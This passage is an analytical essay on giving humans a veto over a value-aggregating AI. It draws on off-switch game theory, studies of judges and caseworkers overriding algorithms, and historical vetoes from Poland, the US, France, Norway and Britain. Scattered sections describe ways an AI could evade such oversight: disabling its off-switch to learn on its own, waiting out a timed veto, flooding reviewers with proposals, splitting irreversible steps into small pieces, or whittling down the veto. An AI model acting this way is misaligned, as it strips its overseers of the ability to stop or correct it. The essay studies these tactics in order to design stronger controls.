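In the fuller model, the human errs less often when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 5, the human misjudges an action worth 1 about 45% of the time, an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and an action worth 50 about once in 22,000 decisions. If people behaved like this, a veto would work best for the most important decisions.

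Designers could make the robot less certain so that it defers more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes the robot less useful. They also found that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from, and an AI that plans for a whole society has a great many.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) replaced the perfect human with one of limited judgement, who chooses reliably when one option is much better but almost at random when two are nearly equal. An earlier reworking, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), had an irrational human who always picked the worse option, which Benavoli and colleagues call counterintuitive. In the 2025 game, the human tells the robot some preferences before it decides, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better, and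 the robot uses them to estimate how much the human would like a new recipe.

One proof shows that a robot with no uncertainty about a human's preferences should never defer to that human if the human is imperfectly rational. A robot that is uncertain should sometimes defer, depending on how its uncertainty compares with the human's unreliability. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. When communicating carried a penalty, a robot without uncertainty had no reason to defer even to a perfectly rational human, because asking incurred the penalty and taught it nothing.

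In a follow-up, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) showed that people who have to choose between options they cannot compare look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently when they face the same pair again. A Last Judge could easily be in this position if the predicted future is better in some ways and worse in others.

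In all these models, the person with the switch is also the one whose preferences count. A veto-holder over a value-aggregating AI decides for millions of other people, and may fully understand an output but still block it when most of them want it. If the AI serves the population, every such disagreement adds to e. A sincere, well-informed mayor whose preferences differ from the residents' on 40% of plans reaches the threshold in the first example.

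Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their robot can learn about the human's preferences only from how the human uses the switch. An AI with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. A value-aggregating AI would have many other sources. The game therefore gives an uncertain AI a reason to accept a veto, but designers cannot rely on that reason alone to keep the switch working.

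### What happened when people overrode algorithms

Researchers have measured how well people override algorithms in courts and child-welfare offices. The best-known studies predate 2025 and are about simple scoring tools much weaker than today's AI, but they cover real officials making decisions with serious consequences.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, who handled 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020 with the help of an algorithm. The algorithm added up points for factors such as age and criminal history and recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

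A defendant in jail cannot skip a court date or be arrested for a new crime outside, so nobody can observe whether a particular detention was necessary. Because the court assigned judges to cases nearly at random, Angelova and colleagues could use differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate how defendants would have behaved if released. They then compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants, so that a judge did not count as mistaken just for preferring to release more people.

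On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had overridden the algorithm at random.

The better judges resembled the others in politics and years of experience, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money problems, which the algorithm did not consider, and less on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were more easily swayed by dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in results.

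These figures count against a veto only if everyone agrees on what the algorithm should achieve. Bail judges in that city had one lawful aim, to prevent misconduct before trial, but sentencing judges have several. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied sentencing in Virginia, where courts had begun using risk scores in the early 2000s to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison.

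The scores did influence judges. Offenders who barely qualified for a recommendation to avoid prison received sentences about 23% shorter than those who barely missed it. Yet fewer than half of the offenders with that recommendation avoided jail or prison, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

Judges were systematically lenient towards young offenders, who had high risk scores but whom courts have traditionally blamed less. Using the scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the 2024 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac concluded that following every recommendation would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

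Someone who cared only about predicting crime would call the judges' leniency toward young people a mistake, while someone who thinks young people deserve less punishment would say the judges corrected the algorithm. The same dispute could arise over a veto on aggregated values, and no one can measure f until people agree on which blocked outputs were good.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used data on 11,802 reports to examine whether workers could spot the errors.

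The tool labelled the riskiest reports as mandatory investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Workers investigated 66% of all reports that carried the label but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They did better when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. More than half of the understated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in the same range.

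De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. The workers could check the score because they heard the original call and could look up the family's records. They had learned to do the job before the tool existed. The tool also gave a number without an explanation, and workers who got an explanation might have trusted it and stopped checking the records.

Even so, the workers investigated most of the reports labelled by mistake. They dropped 43% of them, compared with 34% of all labelled reports. If the mayor vetoed 43% of harmful plans and 34% of good ones, the veto over the budget AI would stop being worthwhile once a false stop cost about $2.6 million, instead of $16 million. The comparison is rough because the 34% includes some reports labelled by mistake, so it overstates the workers' rate of false stops.

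### Why overrides go wrong

A person who overrides an algorithm also has a reputation to protect. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for the judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended. A veto-holder would face similar pressure, because people will blame them if an approved output causes a disaster, but few will learn what a blocked output would have done for them. This pushes a cautious veto-holder towards false stops.

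An official recommendation can have the opposite effect by giving an official someone else to blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which fits the idea that they made judges less likely to be blamed for leniency. An AI that recommended its own output could similarly make approval the safe choice for a veto-holder's career.

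Public attention does not seem to make people better at deciding when to override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates barely changed, so the judges' decisions had not become more accurate.

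Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, drew a harsher conclusion from earlier research of this kind. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world, and argued that most evidence showed people could not reliably do what any of these policies called for. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, others kept final discretion with an official, and the strictest called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term.

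People tend to defer to automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check them. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct about three times as often as they were. Explaining a system's recommendations sometimes increases people's trust in the wrong ones.

Green's second objection is that a human check makes it easier to adopt a bad algorithm. Officials feel safe using a system they would otherwise reject, and when it fails, the blame falls on a junior employee who had little power over it. Cederborg made a similar point about teams that launch an AI because they trust the Last Judge.

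In the budget example, the mayor's veto reduces the expected loss from $2 million to $0.498 million when false stops cost little. False confidence in the veto could cancel that benefit. If the city relies on the mayor and buys a worse AI, raising the share of harmful plans from 2% to about 9.5%, the expected loss returns to $2 million. With an AI any worse than that, the city would be better off with the original AI and no veto.

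Green would require an agency to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human check works, and to get public approval before using it. His criticism concerns people who review single decisions as a machine produces them. It is a strong argument against having a mayor veto individual budget items, but it does not rule out a veto over whether to run the AI at all, which his own proposal includes.

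### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

The abstract of Angelova and colleagues' bail study, published in a journal in 2025, shows that its main findings are unchanged. *Man and machine* (2026), a later review of AI in the courts, confirms that judges often override algorithms. In one trial, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Participants in laboratory studies have been less responsive, and in one study they changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. People therefore keep some independent judgement when an algorithm advises them, but frequent disagreement is little evidence of whether the person or the algorithm is right.

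*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tests people on newer kinds of AI. It analyses 122 questions that researchers passed to people because an AI had low confidence in its answers. The AI was wrong on 76 of them. When participants saw the AI's two leading answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right. On the questions it had got wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and they adopted the AI's wrong answers more often than not.

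The questions the AI got wrong matter most for a veto, and seeing its answers helped least on those questions. This is a reason for a veto-holder to form a view of the problem before looking at the AI's output.

AI agents add a further difficulty because they carry out tasks in many steps, and a reviewer has to check a long record of actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people check such records. Participants using an existing display of the agent's steps and summaries missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. When the researchers tried new designs, participants became more confident in their decisions but not meaningfully more accurate.

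A mayor with a better-designed budget report might feel more certain without catching more harmful clauses. Anyone testing a veto should therefore count the errors the holder catches, since the holder's confidence is a poor guide.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on human oversight as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks with substitute measures of success. So there are few studies like the one in Allegheny County, where trained people faced real errors in their ordinary work.

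### From many small decisions to one enormous one

The evidence applies most directly to a veto that someone uses every week. A mayor who reviews hundreds of budget items is in much the same position as a bail judge, and the bail results suggest that the mayor could easily do more harm than good.

A Last Judge would decide once and might study a predicted future for months, whereas the bail judges usually made up their minds from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The task may also be easier in one respect. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people are better at recognising a plain error, such as a dog labelled as a cat, than at predicting which defendants will return to court. That is a reason to limit a Last Judge to broad questions, such as whether everyone is dead.

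The Allegheny workers benefited most from being able to compare the score with the original call and the family's records. A mayor can at least read the residents' survey answers. No such record exists of humanity's extrapolated wishes, so the Judge would depend on the AI's own account of them.

Higher stakes raise the cost of both errors. Dividing both sides of the earlier condition shows how accurate a veto-holder must be:

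s/f > ((1 − p)/p) × (B/H)

If a false stop only delays a good outcome by a year, the loss (B) is tiny compared with the harm of losing everything (H), and even a poor judge is worth having. But if a false stop permanently deprives humanity of a future as good as the feared one is bad, B equals H. When 2% of outputs are harmful, the Judge would then have to be 49 times as likely to stop a harmful output as a good one just to prevent as much harm as it caused. The Allegheny workers were only about 1.3 times as likely to drop a mistaken label as to drop labels in general.

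At p = 50%, a veto-holder only needs to judge better than chance. The case for a veto is therefore strongest before the first launch, when nobody can yet conclude from a track record that p is small.

Choosing a good Judge would be hard. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge and could estimate that one in ten judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates were too imprecise to show reliably how well each judge performed. A Last Judge would have no earlier cases. Designers could give candidates trial predictions, some with planted faults, and measure how many faulty and how many sound predictions each candidate rejected. This would give estimates of s and f, but only for faults the designers had already thought of.

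## Should the veto be absolute, or only delay?

The harm from a mistaken veto depends on how long it lasts. In the budget example, the mayor's veto stopped being worthwhile once each blocked good plan cost the city about $16 million. A mayor who can only hold a plan up for 60 days will rarely do that much damage. But delaying a harmful plan only helps if somebody uses the time to reject or repair it.

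Nobody has tried an absolute or a delaying veto on an AI that aggregates human values and has real power. Countries have used both kinds on parliaments, which also turn the wishes of many people into one decision.

### The Polish parliament and the liberum veto

Every deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, held a notorious absolute veto called the liberum veto (Latin for "free veto"). All nobles were supposed to be equal, so the Sejm had to agree unanimously. A deputy could end the session by shouting "I do not allow!" This also cancelled everything the Sejm had already passed in that session, because a session's laws counted as a single whole.

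People usually date the first use of the liberum veto to 1652, when a deputy named Władysław Siciński used it. He blocked only an extension of the session beyond its legal time limit, but he set a precedent. In 1669 a deputy broke up a Sejm before it had finished its business, and the Sejm of 1688 collapsed before it had chosen its presiding officer.

About 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763, and 53 of them passed no laws. The liberum veto caused 32 of those failures, affecting about a fifth of all Sejms. Failures became more common over time. Under King Augustus II, who reigned from 1697 to 1733, 10 of 18 sessions passed nothing, and over the next thirty years only one session passed anything.

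Russia and Prussia wanted a weak neighbour and found that they could stop a reform by bribing a single deputy. If each of 150 deputies independently has a 1% chance of objecting or taking a bribe, at least one will do so in 78% of sessions.

Deputies eventually got round the rule by declaring the Sejm a "confederation", which could decide by majority. In the 1760s reformers won majority voting on most economic and tax matters, but in 1768 conservatives with foreign backing had the veto written into a set of protected laws. It took a confederated Sejm to pass the Constitution of 3 May 1791, which abolished the veto. Within four years Poland's neighbours had divided up what was left of the country.

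Defenders of the liberum veto credit it with restraining kings and protecting religious toleration while absolute monarchs ruled much of Europe. The Polish disaster is only partly evidence against absolute vetoes, because every deputy also held this one, and each use destroyed a whole session's work. Vetoes in the UN Security Council are also absolute, but only the five permanent members hold them, and each veto blocks a single resolution.

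A Last Judge would still share one of the Sejm's weaknesses. Anyone who wanted to stop the AI would only need to bribe, frighten or mislead one person, and nobody could reverse the veto.

### Why the American convention rejected an absolute veto

On 4 June 1787, the delegates drafting the US Constitution debated whether the executive should have an absolute veto over laws. According to the notes in ConSource's *Monday June 4. In Committee of the whole*, James Wilson and Alexander Hamilton proposed one. Wilson argued that without it the legislature could strip the executive of its powers at any moment. Both thought an executive would seldom use it.

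Benjamin Franklin had seen such a veto in colonial Pennsylvania, where he said the governor constantly used it to extort money. No good law could pass without a private bargain with him. Eventually the assembly began routinely sending him payment orders along with its bills, so that he could collect the money before he signed. Even while Indians were attacking settlers in the west, he would not agree to defence measures until the assembly exempted his estate from taxation.

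The governor's only formal power was to refuse, but he used it to make money. A mayor with an absolute veto over the whole city budget could do much the same, by telling the people who run the AI that the budget will pass only if it includes a stadium. The more urgently the city needs a budget, the more the mayor can demand.

Wilson replied that Pennsylvania's old governors had owed their jobs to a distant empire, whereas the people would choose the new executive and the Constitution would fix the salary. His reply addresses the objection about money better than the one about power. George Mason expected an executive to block necessary laws until he controlled every appointment to office, and a fixed salary would not prevent that. All ten states present voted against the absolute veto.

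Pierce Butler then proposed a veto that would only suspend a law for a set time. Elbridge Gerry objected that suspending useful laws could do all the harm delegates feared from blocking them, and that suspension would still fail to stop bad laws. All ten states rejected this proposal too, and the delegates settled on a veto that two-thirds of each house could override.

Gerry made the best short case against a veto that only delays. He objected that a useful law may be worthless by the time it takes effect, while the supporters of a bad law may simply wait. His objection holds whenever good proposals are urgent and the supporters of bad ones are patient.

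### Hamilton on the veto that nobody dares to use

Hamilton lost the vote, and the following March he defended the compromise in *The Federalist 73* (Hamilton 1788), an essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution. He argued that a veto is useful even if the president is no wiser than Congress, because Congress can make mistakes and the same passion or interest is unlikely to sway both at once. This is the reasoning behind Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, in which another screener helps if its errors are independent.

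He admitted that a power to prevent bad laws can also prevent good ones. But he thought American legislatures changed the law far too often, so anything that kept the law as it was would probably do more good than harm. In his view, the benefit of stopping many bad laws would make up for the loss of a few good ones.

That answer depends on the status quo being tolerable. It may have suited the American states of the 1780s, but it is much weaker if the status quo is an epidemic the AI could end or a faulty set of rules under which the AI is already spending money.

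Hamilton worried more that a president would be too timid to use the veto than that he would use it too often. Even a British king, he wrote, would hesitate to refuse a bill that both houses had passed, and would rather use his influence to kill it before it reached him. Someone afraid to defeat a law alone might still send it back for reconsideration, because the law would fail only if a good part of the legislature agreed with him. A milder veto would give less offence, so its holder would use it more and might stop more bad laws. Hamilton also expected the veto to prevent some bad laws without being used, since legislators who knew that someone could obstruct them would often not try to pass them.

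His evidence was thin. He could point to New York, where a council of the governor and senior judges had used a similar veto freely and often successfully, and had won over some of its opponents. The British example is harder to interpret. Hamilton had told the convention that no king had used the royal veto since the revolution of 1688, and had offered this as proof that an absolute veto was safe. (Queen Anne had refused a militia bill in 1708.) Franklin said the king never needed to refuse anything because his ministers bribed members of Parliament so thoroughly. An unused veto may therefore mean that its holder is restrained, or that they are getting what they want in some other way.

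The argument about timidity applies strongly to a Last Judge, who would have to cancel the combined wishes of humanity with one word. A judge who could answer "not yet" would find it easier to raise a half-formed doubt. Such a judge would stop more harmful outputs and probably more good ones, but each mistake would do less harm.

### Louis XVI's delaying veto

France faced the same choice in 1789. At the end of August, at least 1,500 men tried to march from Paris to Versailles because they feared that the king would get a veto over the new National Assembly. Several leading supporters of an absolute veto insisted that in practice it would only delay laws, since no king could keep refusing what the nation kept asking for. The Assembly chose a suspensive veto, which by law could only delay legislation.

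The National Assembly's *The Constitution of 1791* gave Louis XVI two months to accept or refuse each decree. He refused with the words "The King will examine." The legislature that had passed the decree could not send it to him again, but if the next two legislatures both passed it in the same terms, it became law without his consent. Each legislature sat for two years, so a decree that Louis refused in late 1791 could not become law without his consent until a legislature elected in 1795 had passed it.

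The constitution exempted taxes and charges against ministers from the king's veto, but not emergency measures. Even when the legislature declared a decree urgent and skipped the usual three readings, the king could delay it for years.

Louis used the veto to protect two groups that revolutionaries feared: émigrés who had fled abroad, some of whom were raising troops, and priests who refused to swear loyalty to the new order. By the summer of 1792 France was at war with Austria, and Louis blocked decrees to deport these priests and to set up a camp of 20,000 soldiers near Paris. Parisians nicknamed him Monsieur Veto, and on 10 August an uprising overthrew the monarchy. *Suspensive Veto*, an entry in the online history Liberty, Equality, Fraternity, concludes that his vetoes helped destroy his popular support and made his fall much easier.

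The war and the king's attempt to flee in 1791 had already greatly reduced trust in him, so the vetoes were not the only cause. But the vetoes show that a long delay can amount to a refusal, as a delay of more than three years did to people who expected an invading army within weeks. They removed the king instead of waiting, and no decree ever passed through all three legislatures needed to override a veto.

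### Norway's six-year wait

Norway's 1814 constitution had a very similar rule, which worked for decades. If three successive parliaments passed the same bill, it became law even if the king never signed it. Elections came every three years, so a king could delay a law for about six years.

The Norwegian parliament, the Storting, voted to abolish the nobility in 1815 and again in 1818, and the crown vetoed the bill both times. In 1821 the Storting passed it a third time. King Charles John strongly opposed the bill and gathered troops near the capital that summer, but he had no legal way left to stop it. Living nobles could keep their titles for life.

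The rule survived in Norway partly because abolishing the nobility was not urgent. The country had few nobles, and a six-year delay did little harm. Voters had two chances to elect a Storting that would drop the idea, so by 1821 the king could hardly claim that support for it was temporary.

The Norwegian constitution let the Storting override the king's veto of an ordinary bill, but it did not specify whether he could veto a constitutional amendment. For years the Storting tried to enact an amendment that would bring government ministers into its debates, where members could question them. King Oscar II repeatedly refused it and claimed an absolute veto over amendments. In 1880 the Storting passed it for the third time and declared it valid without his approval, but his ministers would not put it into effect.

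The Storting impeached the ministers in 1883. The court that tried them included more members of parliament than judges, and in 1884 it removed the prime minister, Christian August Selmer, and most of his colleagues from office. The king soon had to appoint the leader of the opposition as prime minister.

The veto had worked peacefully when the nobility was abolished, but it broke down over a change to the rules because nobody had written down who had the last word. The same question would come up early with an AI that may rewrite itself, and the people arguing over it might not have a court that the AI had to obey.

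### The House of Lords

The unelected British House of Lords could once block almost any bill permanently. In 1909 it blocked a budget, and the elected House of Commons responded with the Parliament Act of 1911. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* gives the reasoning: the Lords may ask the Commons to think again, but the elected house should eventually get its way.

The 1911 Act let a bill become law without the Lords' consent once the Commons had passed it in three successive sessions, each usually about a year long. A second Act in 1949 cut this to two sessions. According to the Hansard Society's *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024), the conditions now amount to a delay of at least 13 months. The Lords can delay bills that deal only with taxes and spending by just one month.

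The Commons has rarely needed the procedure. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), a guide for the lawyers who draft government bills, lists seven Acts passed this way. The first two, both in 1914, concerned the Church in Wales and self-government for Ireland. The third was the Parliament Act of 1949. The rest allowed trials for war crimes (1991), changed the system for European elections (1999), equalised the age of consent (2000) and banned hunting with dogs (2004). On three other occasions the Lords accepted a bill when it came back.

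Those numbers understate the rule's effect, because the Lords often give way in the first session when they know they will eventually lose. The Hansard Society says nobody can accurately estimate how often this happens. The Commons' power to override the Lords discourages them from using their veto, much as Hamilton expected a veto to silently discourage bad laws.

A delay can also end a bill. The government introduced the bill for Irish self-government in 1912, but it became law only in September 1914, after the First World War had begun. Parliament suspended it at once, and it never took effect. In 2007 the Lords rejected a bill to allow some fraud trials without a jury. The government had said it would bring the bill back in the next session but never did.

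### The assisted dying vote of 2026

The most recent test concerned a bill to let terminally ill adults in England and Wales choose to end their lives. The Commons backed it twice, by majorities of 55 and then 23, but it ran out of time in the Lords and fell when the session ended in spring 2026 (England and Fox, 2026). Supporters brought a nearly identical bill back to the Commons and suggested using the Parliament Acts if the Lords stalled it again (ABC News, 2026). That would have been the first time the Acts were used for a bill introduced by an ordinary member instead of the government.

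That never happened because the Commons rejected the bill by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, according to Associated Press' *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales* (2026). Janet Daby, a member who had supported the earlier bill, said nightmares about death had made her change sides because she had never been entirely comfortable with her vote.

Without the Lords' delay, the bill would probably have become law. Opponents can say the delay gave members time to discover what they really thought, while supporters can say a few unelected people blocked the bill by prolonging debate after the elected house had approved it twice. We can't tell from the result which is right, because the majority had already shrunk by 32 votes before the bill reached the Lords, and the membership of the Commons had changed a little. The delay may have contributed to a shift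 already under way.

The House of Lords delayed the bill, and the elected house then voted it down. This shows that a veto that only delays can change an outcome without settling who has the final say.

### When delay beats refusal

Delay can bring out new information, allow an election, or simply give people a second chance to vote. Its value depends on whether the second decision is better than the first. The model of the mayor's veto can include this with three more quantities. Let r be the share of delayed harmful plans that people drop on a second look, and g the share of delayed good plans that they drop by mistake. Let d be the cost of merely delaying a good plan, as a fraction of the cost B of losing it. The expected loss with a suspensive veto is then:

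p·(1 − s·r)·H + (1 − p)·f·(g + (1 − g)·d)·B

As before, suppose that 2% of plans are harmful and that the mayor objects to 80% of harmful plans and 10% of good ones. Suppose also that half of the delayed harmful plans are dropped after a second review, and that the loss from delaying a good plan is a tenth of the loss from blocking it. The table shows the expected loss per plan.

| Case | Harm (H) | Value of a good plan (B) | No veto | Absolute veto | Suspensive veto |
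|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans are worth little | $100 million | $1 million | $2 million | $0.50 million | $1.21 million |
| Good plans are worth a lot | $100 million | $30 million | $2 million | $3.34 million | $1.49 million |
| The same, but a fifth of delayed good plans are lost too | $100 million | $30 million | $2 million | $3.34 million | $2.02 million |
| Harmful plans are catastrophic | $10 billion | $30 million | $200 million | $42.9 million | $120 million |

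In the second case, an absolute veto is worse than no veto, but a suspensive veto is better than none. That advantage is fragile, and it disappears in the third case, where the second look stops a fifth of the delayed good plans as well as half of the harmful ones. In the last case, the mayor should have an absolute veto, because letting half of the detected catastrophes through after 60 days does far more harm than all the mistaken refusals combined.

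Gerry in effect argued that r is close to 0 and d is close to 1. The British record suggests that he was too pessimistic about parliaments, but it cannot be used to estimate r because people disagree about which of the bills were harmful.

### What has to happen before a veto lapses

City B's mayor had a veto that expired after 60 days, whether or not anyone had reconsidered the budget. The French, Norwegian and British vetoes didn't expire on a timer. A blocked bill stayed blocked unless elected legislators passed it again. A suspensive veto over an AI should also require this second approval, because an AI could easily wait out a veto that expires on its own.

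Deciding who should pass a blocked plan again is harder. If the mayor blocks a budget and the AI runs the same method on the same survey answers, it will produce the same budget, and its second approval will mean nothing. The three Norwegian parliaments took six years because voters elected each one afresh, while an AI could approve its own plan three times in a morning. For the second decision to count as a second opinion, the city would have to tell residents about the mayor's objection and survey them again, or give the decision to the council.

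A designer must also decide whether the proposal may change during the delay. France and Norway required the same text each time, and Britain requires nearly the same text. This stops the Commons from slipping something new past the Lords, but also makes it hard to use anything learned in the meantime. The problem arose over assisted dying, when the Hansard Society asked whether the Commons could amend the returning bill without losing its right to override the Lords.

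The Parliament Act offers a partial answer by letting the Commons send the unchanged bill to the Lords with a separate list of suggested amendments, which take effect only if the Lords agree. If the Lords reject the amendments, the original bill can still become law. Similarly, a budget AI could resubmit its blocked budget with a separate list of changes that answer the mayor's objection. The mayor could accept the changes, but the AI could not use them to pass a different budget without the mayor's agreement.

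An election between the two decisions gives the public a say, although it does not formally restart the British procedure. In early 2024 the government wanted to pass a bill on sending asylum seekers to Rwanda. The Hansard Society pointed out that only nine months of the parliament remained, so the Lords could have delayed the bill until after the next general election and left the decision to the next government. They let it through that April. A delay long enough to include an election is more democratic than a shorter one, but it is also closer to a refusal.

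### When delay fails

A veto that can only delay gives little protection against an irreversible act whose supporters are determined. If an AI plans to release an organism that will spread around the world, a 60-day delay helps only if someone changes their mind in that time. Otherwise the AI releases the organism 60 days later, and no later vote can undo the release. A bad law is different, because a later parliament can repeal it.

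In an emergency, a delay can be as dangerous as an absolute veto. Suppose the budget AI proposes spending $2 million immediately on a flood barrier because a river will burst its banks in ten days. A mayor who delays the spending by 60 days has blocked the proposal, even if the rules only allow a delay. The power to delay also gives the mayor the bargaining power Franklin described, because the city will make large concessions to get the barrier approved before the flood.

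The usual remedy is to exempt urgent measures from the veto, but this invites abuse because anyone who wants to avoid the veto can call any measure urgent. It would be safer to let urgent measures take effect immediately only if they can be undone, and to have them expire soon unless people confirm them. This would allow sandbags during a flood, but not demolishing a neighbourhood to widen the river.

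An AI may make proposals much faster than people can review them, a problem no parliament has had. Suppose it makes 500 proposals a day and the mayor's office can examine 20. If each proposal takes effect after 60 days unless the office vetoes it, 96% will take effect without anybody having read them, and the city will have almost no veto. If each proposal must instead wait until somebody reads it, the backlog will grow by 480 a day and most proposals will never take effect, which amounts to an absolute veto on whichever ones the office doesn't reach.

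A longer delay would not help, because the AI would fill the extra time with more proposals. The city could limit the AI to as many decisions as people can review, but that would give up much of the benefit of a fast AI. The mayor could also approve general rules and then check a random sample of the decisions made under them. Sampling is good at catching a fault that affects many decisions, but it can easily miss a single disastrous one. Either way, the delay should last until a specified review, such as a public hearing or a new survey, is complete, rather than for a fixed number of days, because an AI can do far more in a day than the people checking it can.

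A fast AI can also start preparing for a plan while people are still discussing it. If the mayor delays a new bus network but the AI keeps ordering buses, signing leases and hiring drivers, cancelling the network after 60 days may cost more than accepting it. A delay therefore has to cover the preparations for a plan as well as the plan itself.

### An absolute veto for steps that nobody can undo

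These failures suggest a mixed design, in which the veto-holder can only delay most outputs but can refuse irreversible steps outright. The holder could also refuse any change that the AI proposes to the veto itself. In the city, it might look like this:

| What the AI proposes | What the mayor can do | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Moving $5 million from roads to buses | Delay it | The city surveys residents again and the council decides |
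| Closing an unsafe bridge today | Reopen it later | The closure ends after 14 days unless the mayor confirms it |
| Selling the land under the bus depot | Refuse it, with no override | The city keeps the land, and the AI may ask again next year |
| Shortening the mayor's power of delay | Refuse it, with no override | The rule stays until people change it |

Irreversible steps may deserve different treatment because refusing one usually keeps the choice open. If the mayor wrongly refuses to sell the land, the city can sell it next year, perhaps under a different mayor, but if he wrongly allows the sale, the city may never get the land back. Launching an AI that can rewrite or replace itself is an irreversible step, so a Last Judge's absolute veto over the launch is easier to defend than one over everything the AI does afterwards.

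Sometimes, though, a refusal is irreversible too. If a patient dies while the mayor is refusing a treatment programme, that loss is as permanent as the loss of the land. When both approval and refusal would be irreversible, the mixed design gives no guidance, and the designer again has to compare how likely and how large the two errors are.

Somebody also has to decide which steps are irreversible. A mayor would be tempted to classify every step that way, and the AI would classify none that way if it were trying to get its plans passed. In Britain, the Speaker of the House of Commons certifies which bills are purely financial and so exempt from the longer delay. A city could give a similar task to an official who answers to neither the mayor nor the people running the AI. That official would have to consider related steps together, because the AI could otherwise avoid the irreversible label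 by selling the depot in small pieces.

British law already contains a small version of this design. The House of Lords can only delay most bills, but it kept an absolute veto over any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. The Commons gets the last word on most bills because voters can remove its members, and a parliament that postponed elections would escape that check.

The exception has a weakness, because the Commons might use the Parliament Act to delete it and then use the Act again to postpone the election. The UK's highest court discussed this in the Jackson case of 2005. According to the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, five of the nine judges thought the Commons could not get around the exception this way. Lord Bingham thought it could, though he considered the situation unlikely to arise. The judges' remarks do not bind later courts, because the case was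 about something else.

That case was about whether the 1949 Act was valid. The Commons had used the 1911 procedure to shorten the Lords' delay without their consent, and the court ruled that this was lawful. An AI able to do the same to its veto-holder could reduce a 60-day delay to 30 days, then to one, without breaking any rule. The absolute veto should therefore cover changes to the veto, including changes made in several steps. The rules should be explicit about this, because Norway's constitution left the question open and it took an impeachment to settle it.

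But if nobody can change the veto without the holder's agreement, a corrupt or foolish holder can keep it forever. Poland's protected laws of 1768 had this effect, and reformers escaped only by meeting under rules that suspended the veto. The absolute veto should therefore apply to changes the AI proposes, not to changes people make themselves. The residents could keep the power to shorten or abolish the mayor's delay, for example by passing the same change in two councils with an election in between. The AI should have no part in starting that process or counting the votes.

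## How hard should it be to overturn a veto, and how does that change what is proposed?

So far the budget AI has drafted its plans without considering the mayor. A few were harmful, and the mayor stopped some of them. In practice, whoever drafts a plan usually knows who can block it and writes it to get past that person. A rule for overturning vetoes changes the draft again, because the proposer can also succeed by getting the veto overturned. The veto can be almost worthless if the threshold for overturning it is low, or absolute if it is high, so a designer has to work out how the AI would respond in each case.

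### How a proposer adapts to a veto

The standard model comes from school finance. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, considered school officials who propose a budget that local voters can only accept or reject. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a level already set by law. Officials who want as much money as possible will propose the largest budget that a majority prefers to that fallback.

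An AI that faces a single veto-holder can reason in the same way. Suppose the options lie on a line, with the status quo at 0, the veto-holder's favourite option (the "ideal") at 0.3 and the AI's ideal at 1. Each judges an option only by its distance from its own ideal. The status quo and 0.6 are both 0.3 away from the holder's ideal, so the holder will accept anything from 0 to 0.6, and the AI proposes 0.6.

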